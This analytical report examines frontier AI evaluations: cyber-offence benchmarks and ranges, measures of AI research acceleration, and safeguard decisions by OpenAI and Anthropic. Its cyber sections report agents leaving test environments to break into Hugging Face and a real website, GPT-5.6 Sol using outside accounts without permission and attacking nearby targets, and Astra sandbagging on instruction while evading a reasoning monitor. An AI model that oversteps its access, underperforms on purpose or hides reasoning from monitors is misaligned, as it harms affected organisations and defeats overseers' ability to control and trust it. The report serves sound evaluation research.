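A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. In the GPT-5.4 tests, a model received credit for a challenge if it succeeded in any of 12 attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 72% chance of getting credit (1 − 0.9¹²), so a high score doesn't mean that a single attempt usually works.

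The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen a rise on its own puzzles similar to OpenAI's jump from 27% to 76% in three months of 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. On AISI's advanced set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

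Each of these puzzles has a solution by design, so the model doesn't have to determine whether a flaw exists. It also doesn't have to choose a worthwhile target, deceive an employee or adapt to a defender. OpenAI acknowledges that the puzzles don't test the abilities needed to turn a single exploit into a large and lasting operation.

### Known flaws and practice networks

CVE-Bench tests models on flaws found in real web applications, such as online shops, rather than on invented puzzles. (CVE is a public catalogue of known flaws.) OpenAI doesn't tell the model which flaw to look for or show it the source code, so the model has to probe the application from outside. OpenAI scores single attempts rather than the best of many to measure consistency, which matters because an attacker who fails repeatedly is more likely to attract attention.

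The flaws are public, so a model's training data may describe some of them. The test also covers only web applications, and OpenAI considers flaws in operating systems more broadly useful to attackers.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. The model gets a broad goal and has to make a plan, break into one machine and use it to reach others. OpenAI counts a scenario as a pass if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

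The pass rates depend partly on which scenarios OpenAI counts. In March 2026 it reported 47% for GPT-5.2, 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 73% for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.2 had no result for four of the 15 scenarios, and the 47% counts those as failures. On the other 11, GPT-5.2 passed 64% and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 91%. Two months later, OpenAI reported 77% for GPT-5.3-Codex because it had dropped two scenarios that every model passed. The model's results on the remaining 13 had not changed.

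GPT-5.5 passed 12 of the 13 scenarios in that later set, and GPT-5.5 Instant, a version meant for quick answers, passed 10. GPT-5.5 Instant had beaten GPT-5.4 on both the puzzles and CVE-Bench, and OpenAI attributes the gap between it and GPT-5.5 to its poor performance on long tasks. Even though cyber operations require no physical work, a model can have many of the separate skills and still fail to complete an operation.

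### Necessary but not sufficient

OpenAI says that excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. It studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. The puzzles test the first skill, the range tests the second, and CVE-Bench tests the third.

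If every skill is necessary and every test detects its skill, a model that does badly on any of the three tests can't be High. Doing well on all three doesn't prove that a model is High, because the tests require the skills only in an easier form, against web applications and lightly defended networks. GPT-5.4 did well on all three, and OpenAI treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out, while acknowledging that it might not be.

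The rule-out is less secure than this logic suggests, because past incidents only show what attacks have required so far, and an agent might cause harm in a different way. An agent that succeeds only 3% of the time would be too unreliable for a careful intrusion into one company, but if it attacked 10,000 organisations, it would still get into about 300. A low consistency score would therefore be poor evidence against the risk of mass attacks.

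A low score is also uninformative if the model didn't try. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP questions and hide this. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment didn't test whether Astra does this unasked.

### AISI's 32-step attack

AISI built a longer range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network from first exploration to complete takeover. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

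A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10. A small gain in reliability could account for the increase. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to pass 96.3% of them to finish three times in ten, and 98.4% to finish six times in ten. Chance could also explain it. If the two checkpoints were equally good and succeeded nine times between them, the newer one would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time.

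The second range, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. It simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier checkpoint never completed the attack because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. The newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the models were still making progress at that limit. A test with a lower limit would have made them look less capable.

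AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. It gives models 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable, and finds the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to every 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

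Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend, but AISI can't say by how much. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

### Separate skills and long operations

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, has measured both separate skills and long operations. Its results for GPT-5.4 appear in OpenAI's system card, and those for the two later models in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

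| Average success rate | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks, single tasks | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, single tasks | 73% | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection, single tasks | 48% | 51% | 52% |
| Long attack scenarios | 11% | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.4 could do most of the single tasks but rarely completed a long scenario. By September 2026 Astra had closed much of that gap. The scenarios require a model to plan, keep track of what it has done and recover from failures. These abilities improved much more than the skills tested separately, which had less room to improve. Small differences between the columns may not mean much, because Irregular gave GPT-5.4 only part of the set and a slightly different number of scenarios.

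Models barely improved at evading detection, the skill that may matter most against a defended network. An evaluator who averaged the three kinds of single task would see steady progress and miss this.

### The evidence that Astra reached the Critical level

By September 2026 the puzzles and CVE-Bench were saturated, and OpenAI retired them. The Critical level concerns attacks that a model carries out on well-defended systems without human help, so OpenAI needed harder tests.

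One of these, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The model gets each flaw and its fix, and has to write an exploit. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then made a version with 20 flaws made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

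OpenAI's own security experts also tested Astra on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the released product's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

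Outside testing supports part of this conclusion. Irregular gave Astra 226 tasks on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and a mobile phone. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest tasks, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When Astra broke into a browser, Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections.

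The two findings may differ because Irregular's tests had no internet access, whereas OpenAI gave Astra web access and more than 40 hours to work on the browser. The companies may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's threshold refers to *many* hardened critical systems, but the detailed public evidence of complete success covers one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI still had to judge how far the result would generalise. Even so, this is much stronger evidence for ruling in a dangerous capability than any biological test in use, because the model itself produced working attacks on real products.

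### A network with no planted route

In December 2026 AISI reported on a complete attack against a better-protected network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with a security company and did not deliberately leave a route through it. AISI's only instruction to the model was to gain administrator control of the research systems.

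GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in earlier ranges. They couldn't have relied on a known solution, because AISI didn't know of one. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

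AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve them. But faults in the range made the attack easier than AISI intended, so the results may overstate how well the models would do against the network it meant to build. A misconfiguration let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, and one of Windows' main security features was off for technical reasons.

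### Defenders, noise and unfamiliar systems

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and AISI didn't penalise models for actions that would have set off alerts.

Defenders matter because agents rely heavily on repeated attempts. If an agent has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and faces no defenders, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts (1 − 0.9³⁰). If each attempt also has a 20% chance of getting the agent detected and permanently shut out, its chance of ever succeeding is at most 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or about 33%, however many attempts it makes.

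Only one of OpenAI's range scenarios imposed a penalty of this kind, by temporarily locking out an agent that triggered too many defences. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed it, and GPT-5.5 passed. These results and Irregular's evasion scores suggest that models can sometimes avoid automatic defences, but much less reliably than they can break in. Skilled human defenders are a harder test, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the Zero Energy result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

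Real networks are also less orderly than simulated ones. Zero Energy was small, with no real users, no outdated equipment and no cloud services for managing logins, which most organisations now use. OpenAI notes that its ranges have fewer distractions than a real network, which makes the best route easier to find. But disorder can also help an attacker, since old and forgotten machines often have known flaws. The National Cyber Security Centre thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

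AISI has tested several models in more realistic conditions, using a copy of one of its own systems with the same detection and defences as the live version. It reports that every model found a weakness worth fixing. Finding a weakness in a defended system still demonstrates less capability than taking it over unnoticed.

These tests also leave out the human attacker. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help someone attack Zero Energy. A skilled person could steer an agent away from dead ends, trick an employee into revealing a password, or decide which stolen data is valuable. An unskilled person might add little but could still choose the target and pay for the computing. Only an uplift trial could measure these effects.

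### Agents that reached real systems

OpenAI disclosed that in the summer of 2026, agents working on ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits, broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.

Irregular reported a smaller incident to OpenAI on July 29. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. The invented name of a practice target happened to match a real website. A model broke into the website, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, and then found and used login details. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data.

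In a test that began on July 25, AISI identified 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the practice network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access but hadn't explained how they could use it. In two of the events, GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services without permission. One of Sol's two attempts failed, and OpenAI doesn't report that it broke into any organisation. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

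The Hugging Face and website break-ins are direct evidence of operational capability. Nobody had prepared those systems for a test, so the agents' success can't have depended on a planted flaw or an artificially simplified network. The agents also broke in without a human attacker directing them.

But the incidents don't show how often agents would succeed against real targets, since the reports cover only cases that someone noticed and don't count failures. The website had a basic weakness, so the break-in is only weak evidence that agents could get into well-defended organisations. In the tests run by AISI and Irregular, the models also had weaker safeguards than the public versions. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after its test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. That suggests the agents were not especially good at hiding, although they may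 not have been trying.

The incidents also reflect what a model tends to do, which is different from what it can do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But Astra was able to attack such a target when OpenAI later instructed it to. Counting incidents would therefore make Astra look less capable than Sol, even though Astra is the stronger attacker.

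Attacks by outsiders are even harder to interpret. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but not how much the AI contributed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet the launch of GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe. This is good evidence that releasing a model with such scores doesn't quickly lead to disaster, but weaker evidence about what the model can do. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and a capable attacker may need months to prepare or may not want to cause a catastrophe.

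## Testing AI research capability, from machine-learning questions to running projects

No single test can prove that a model speeds up AI research, whereas a working exploit in a hacking test proves that the model can hack. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds concern faster progress inside the company that built the model. That speedup takes months to appear and depends on many people as well as the model.

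Testing a model's knowledge of machine learning is a poor way to screen for dangerous AI research capability. A novice who wants to make a weapon may lack facts that a model can supply, but OpenAI's researchers already know machine learning and gain little from a model that can explain it. The field also publishes so many of its textbooks, papers and programs that the leading models all have this knowledge, so a test of it can't rule any of them out.

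OpenAI began by testing models with questions. Its 2024 system card for o1 describes 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems based on its interviews for research engineers. Models soon did well on them, but OpenAI cautioned that such problems take about an hour, while real research takes from a month to more than a year. Good answers show less about a model than about a job candidate, because a candidate who knows the material has usually learned it by doing longer projects, while a model may have learned it from text alone.

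### Engineering tasks with a score

Evaluators then gave models a computer and a task that software could grade. OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The agent trains a model on the data provided and submits the model's predictions, and software compares their score with the human leaderboard. When OpenAI introduced the test in 2024, the best agent earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the competitions.

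PaperBench, also from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can read a recent machine-learning paper and write code from scratch that reproduces its results. It uses 20 papers, and an AI judge checks the work against thousands of detailed requirements. In 2025 the best agent scored 21%. Doctoral students who had 48 hours scored 41% on a smaller set of the papers.

METR's RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering problems, under the same time limits. In 2024 the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but about half as high when both had 32 hours in total. The agents wrote and tested code much faster, but the experts made better use of extra time, which matters more in a long project.

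All these scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. Stanford's AI institute reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years are now saturated within months (Stanford HAI, 2026). One example is CORE-Bench, where an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results, which is easier than writing the code from scratch. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

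Anthropic gives every model it releases the same engineering task. The model gets code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

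Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have presumably removed much of the waste from the code they use every day, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all started from the same code. It shows a very large gain in one part of research, improving a program when someone else has chosen the goal and the way to measure it.

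### Whole projects

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents designed all the experiments themselves. They worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Success was the share of the gap that a method closed:

share recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

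Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. Two people working 40-hour weeks would put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' time, though the agents could work in parallel. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which gave the agents a clear target that researchers often lack when they start a project. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic puts into production.

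Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider this weak evidence because reviewers' decisions are so inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

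Kirgis and colleagues devised a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data differs from what it was built for. For each question, the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agent wrote. They could judge it in detail because they had spent months on the same questions.

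The agents did all the engineering. They repaired machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a fault in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer accepted none of the drafts and raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims,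 and neither started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent had many of the same problems, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The result makes it less likely that unsuitable software caused the failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were judging. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Outside testers may therefore be working with a weaker model than the company's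 staff use.

How worrying the result is depends on where progress in AI comes from. Anthropic argues that it mostly comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely from a sudden insight. If so, agents that can do all the engineering could already speed up most of the work, even if they can't write a good paper. If progress depends more on choosing the right question, the same agents would help much less. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of frontier development requires the open-ended research they tested.

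### Measuring the work inside a company

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by studying their own researchers. In *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

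An intern in this sense still needs a lot of help. Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes tasks that failed and tasks whose outcome OpenAI's AI classifier couldn't determine. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. The goal is separate from the High threshold for self-improvement, so reaching it doesn't show whether a model meets that threshold.

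The table shows other measures that the two companies have published.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code that a typical engineer at Anthropic added per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times as much | Counts lines of code, not their value |
| Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, as estimated by 130 research staff at Anthropic in March 2026 | About 4 times as much (median) | People may misjudge their own output |
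| Agents' running time in research at OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday | Counts effort, whether or not it was useful |
| Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI, August 2026 | The highest since records began in January 2025 | Available computing power also grew |

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement as well. Its staff picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. They showed various models the work up to each of those moments and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

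The test favours the model because all these moments involved a human mistake. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If weak and strong choices were equally common, a model that won 64% of the time against weak ones and 20% against strong ones would win 42% overall. The trend suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step, but the results don't show that they choose better than researchers.

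### Perceived and measured speed

People can badly misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

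The developers thought they needed 20% less time with AI, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they needed 19% more, which made them 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey to about 2.7. This is only an illustration, because the error could be larger or smaller for different people using much better tools. Anthropic cites METR's research and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below the survey's estimate.

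METR started a second trial later in 2025 and described the early results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others didn't submit tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial underestimated the time saved.

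Staff surveys are easier to run, but they provide much weaker evidence about danger. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and question framing of Anthropic's staff survey, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

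Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead argues from the eightfold increase in the amount of code at Anthropic. He says this implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

A simple economic model shows how much depends on the quality of the code. Suppose that

research output = (useful code)^0.4 × (other work)^0.6.

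If useful code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. If the new code is so verbose that eight times as many lines contain only three times as much useful code, the factor is 3^0.4, or about 1.6. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now roughly as good as human code, but Anthropic still thinks the true productivity gain is almost certainly less than eightfold.

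### Leading the work without doubling progress

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that these figures use a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude worked at level 3 or above on more than 90% of the work, but did not reach level 5 on any of it.

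Yet in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. The two findings are compatible, because the work that AI speeds up is only part of what determines the pace. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ k],

where s is the share of working time that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose that the tasks Claude leads took up 26% of researchers' time and now take none at all. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If Claude's help also makes everything else 1.3 times as fast, the overall figure is 1.76, still less than double.

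Some of the work still left to people requires judgement. At OpenAI, they set research priorities, decide which results to pursue and choose when to scale up a system. As agents produce more results, these decisions take up a larger part of a project.

People also have to check what agents produce. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because agents write so much code. The company now has Claude review changes before they go into its code. In a retrospective test, these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so an automatic reviewer can't yet replace all the other checks.

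Experiments also need computing power. If research effort and computing power matter equally, and progress rises with the square root of each, doubling the effort alone would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.41. Doubling the pace would take four times the effort. But computing power has grown too, which makes it harder to work out how much of any acceleration AI caused.

A finding about the past few months can also go out of date quickly. The share of work that Claude led had risen from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and Zinner reports that by November Anthropic had declared its threshold for AI research met.

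### Companies that measure themselves

Most of these figures come from the companies whose progress they describe, and AI models often do the rating. For the 26% figure, a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. If Claude tends to overrate work that resembles its own, the figure will be too high. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk and that no standard method exists. Without a standard method, readers can't compare Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's figures.

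The companies' incentives also conflict, because a high figure may impress investors but may also lead to demands for stronger safeguards. An outsider can't easily tell which way a company's choices have pushed the result, especially since staff decide what counts as a task and which tasks to include.

Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to host evaluators from several outside organisations. The evaluators would have access to systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams, and would monitor key measures such as the index.

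METR has already carried out one assessment with a high level of access, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Other experts can't check which interpretation is best without seeing the evidence.

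## Deciding on safeguards when the danger cannot be ruled out

A model may do well on knowledge tests while the evidence about what people could do with it is missing or mixed. The developer can release the model with its usual safeguards and strengthen them if proof of danger appears. It can hold the model back and run slower tests. Or it can release the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution and keep testing.

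Proof may come too late to be useful. For example, developers had released newer models before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues produced results. Holding a model back in the meantime avoids the risk, but nobody gets the benefits. With stronger safeguards, most people can use the model, and the developer can relax the safeguards later if the slower tests are reassuring. This option isn't available for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

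A company can also delay training a model. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted the delay.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. The relevant threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had crossed that threshold.

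Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections unless a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so missing evidence counted in favour of safeguards. The tests of Claude Opus 4 included a trial of written plans, expert red-teaming, virology questions and parts of LAB-Bench, according to a summary of the model's *System card*. Ho and Berg quote the company's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

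Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't sure how uplift in an evaluation translated into real-world uplift, and this was the main unknown. It relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates and had funded longer studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge.

Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of CBRN material. It also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards) and used more powerful classifiers to search for jailbreak attempts afterwards. Some users got access without the blocking classifiers.

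These measures target long chains of help with a weapon. Anthropic did not aim to stop users from learning a single common fact, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent. This approach is sensible because knowledge differs from operational capability.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's parameters. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the parameters. If the parameters take up a terabyte and the limit is 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them out, which gives the company time to notice.

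Anthropic had expected to need these protections soon. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. By applying them early, the company could find and fix faults before a mistake was likely to be catastrophic. It also said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

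### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small gains

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, although the company did not have "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The written tests showed little change. On the virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. It had the highest score on the open-ended ProtocolQA questions but remained below the median expert's 42%. Like earlier models, it beat the 80th percentile of individual experts on the tacit-knowledge set but not the experts' consensus.

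People who worked with the agent found larger differences. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, whereas o3 had averaged 1.5. Two SecureBio virologists also found that it could handle background, experimental design and practical advice in one conversation, while earlier models had needed more separate requests.

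OpenAI then had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that didn't refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because those people already had laboratory experience and judgement. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the agent made mistakes that could set even a partly trained user back by months.

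The clearest evidence of uplift concerned people with more skill than the novices in OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI instead based its decision on the fact that its earlier models had already been close to High, reasoning that several minor improvements could together bring a model to that level. This reasoning suits a threshold with a fixed baseline, but it doesn't show when a model crosses the threshold, and OpenAI could have made much the same argument one model earlier or later.

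The decision activated the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires before it deploys a High model. OpenAI also had people try to defeat the biological safeguards.

### From High to Critical in cyber

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber. The model did well on practice networks, but those tests could not show that it would succeed against defended organisations. As in biology, OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out the capability. OpenAI says it layers its cyber safeguards by training the model to refuse, running classifiers during use, and looking for misuse afterwards.

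On August 7, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Before making a final judgement, it paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, moved tests into isolated environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning for signs of dangerous actions. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

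OpenAI concluded 25 days later, on September 1, that Astra was Critical. The model had produced working attacks on a browser and an operating system, so there was much less doubt than in the biological cases.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In tests that tried to get round the cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards had to stop the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced capabilities.

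The capability finding caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it restarted its largest suspended training run on August 28.

The doubt about Astra lasted less than a month because OpenAI's staff could let the model attack real software under supervision. No developer can test a biological weapon that way. A precaution in biology may therefore last much longer, and the developer needs to explain more clearly what evidence would end it.

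### What separated CB-1 from CB-2

Anthropic's current policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

Anthropic reached this conclusion largely by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model it had also placed below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

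That reasoning fits the threshold's newer wording. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the policy, reports that CB-2 previously covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since version 3.3, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to satisfy, because a model could save a team months of work without being able to replace its best scientist.

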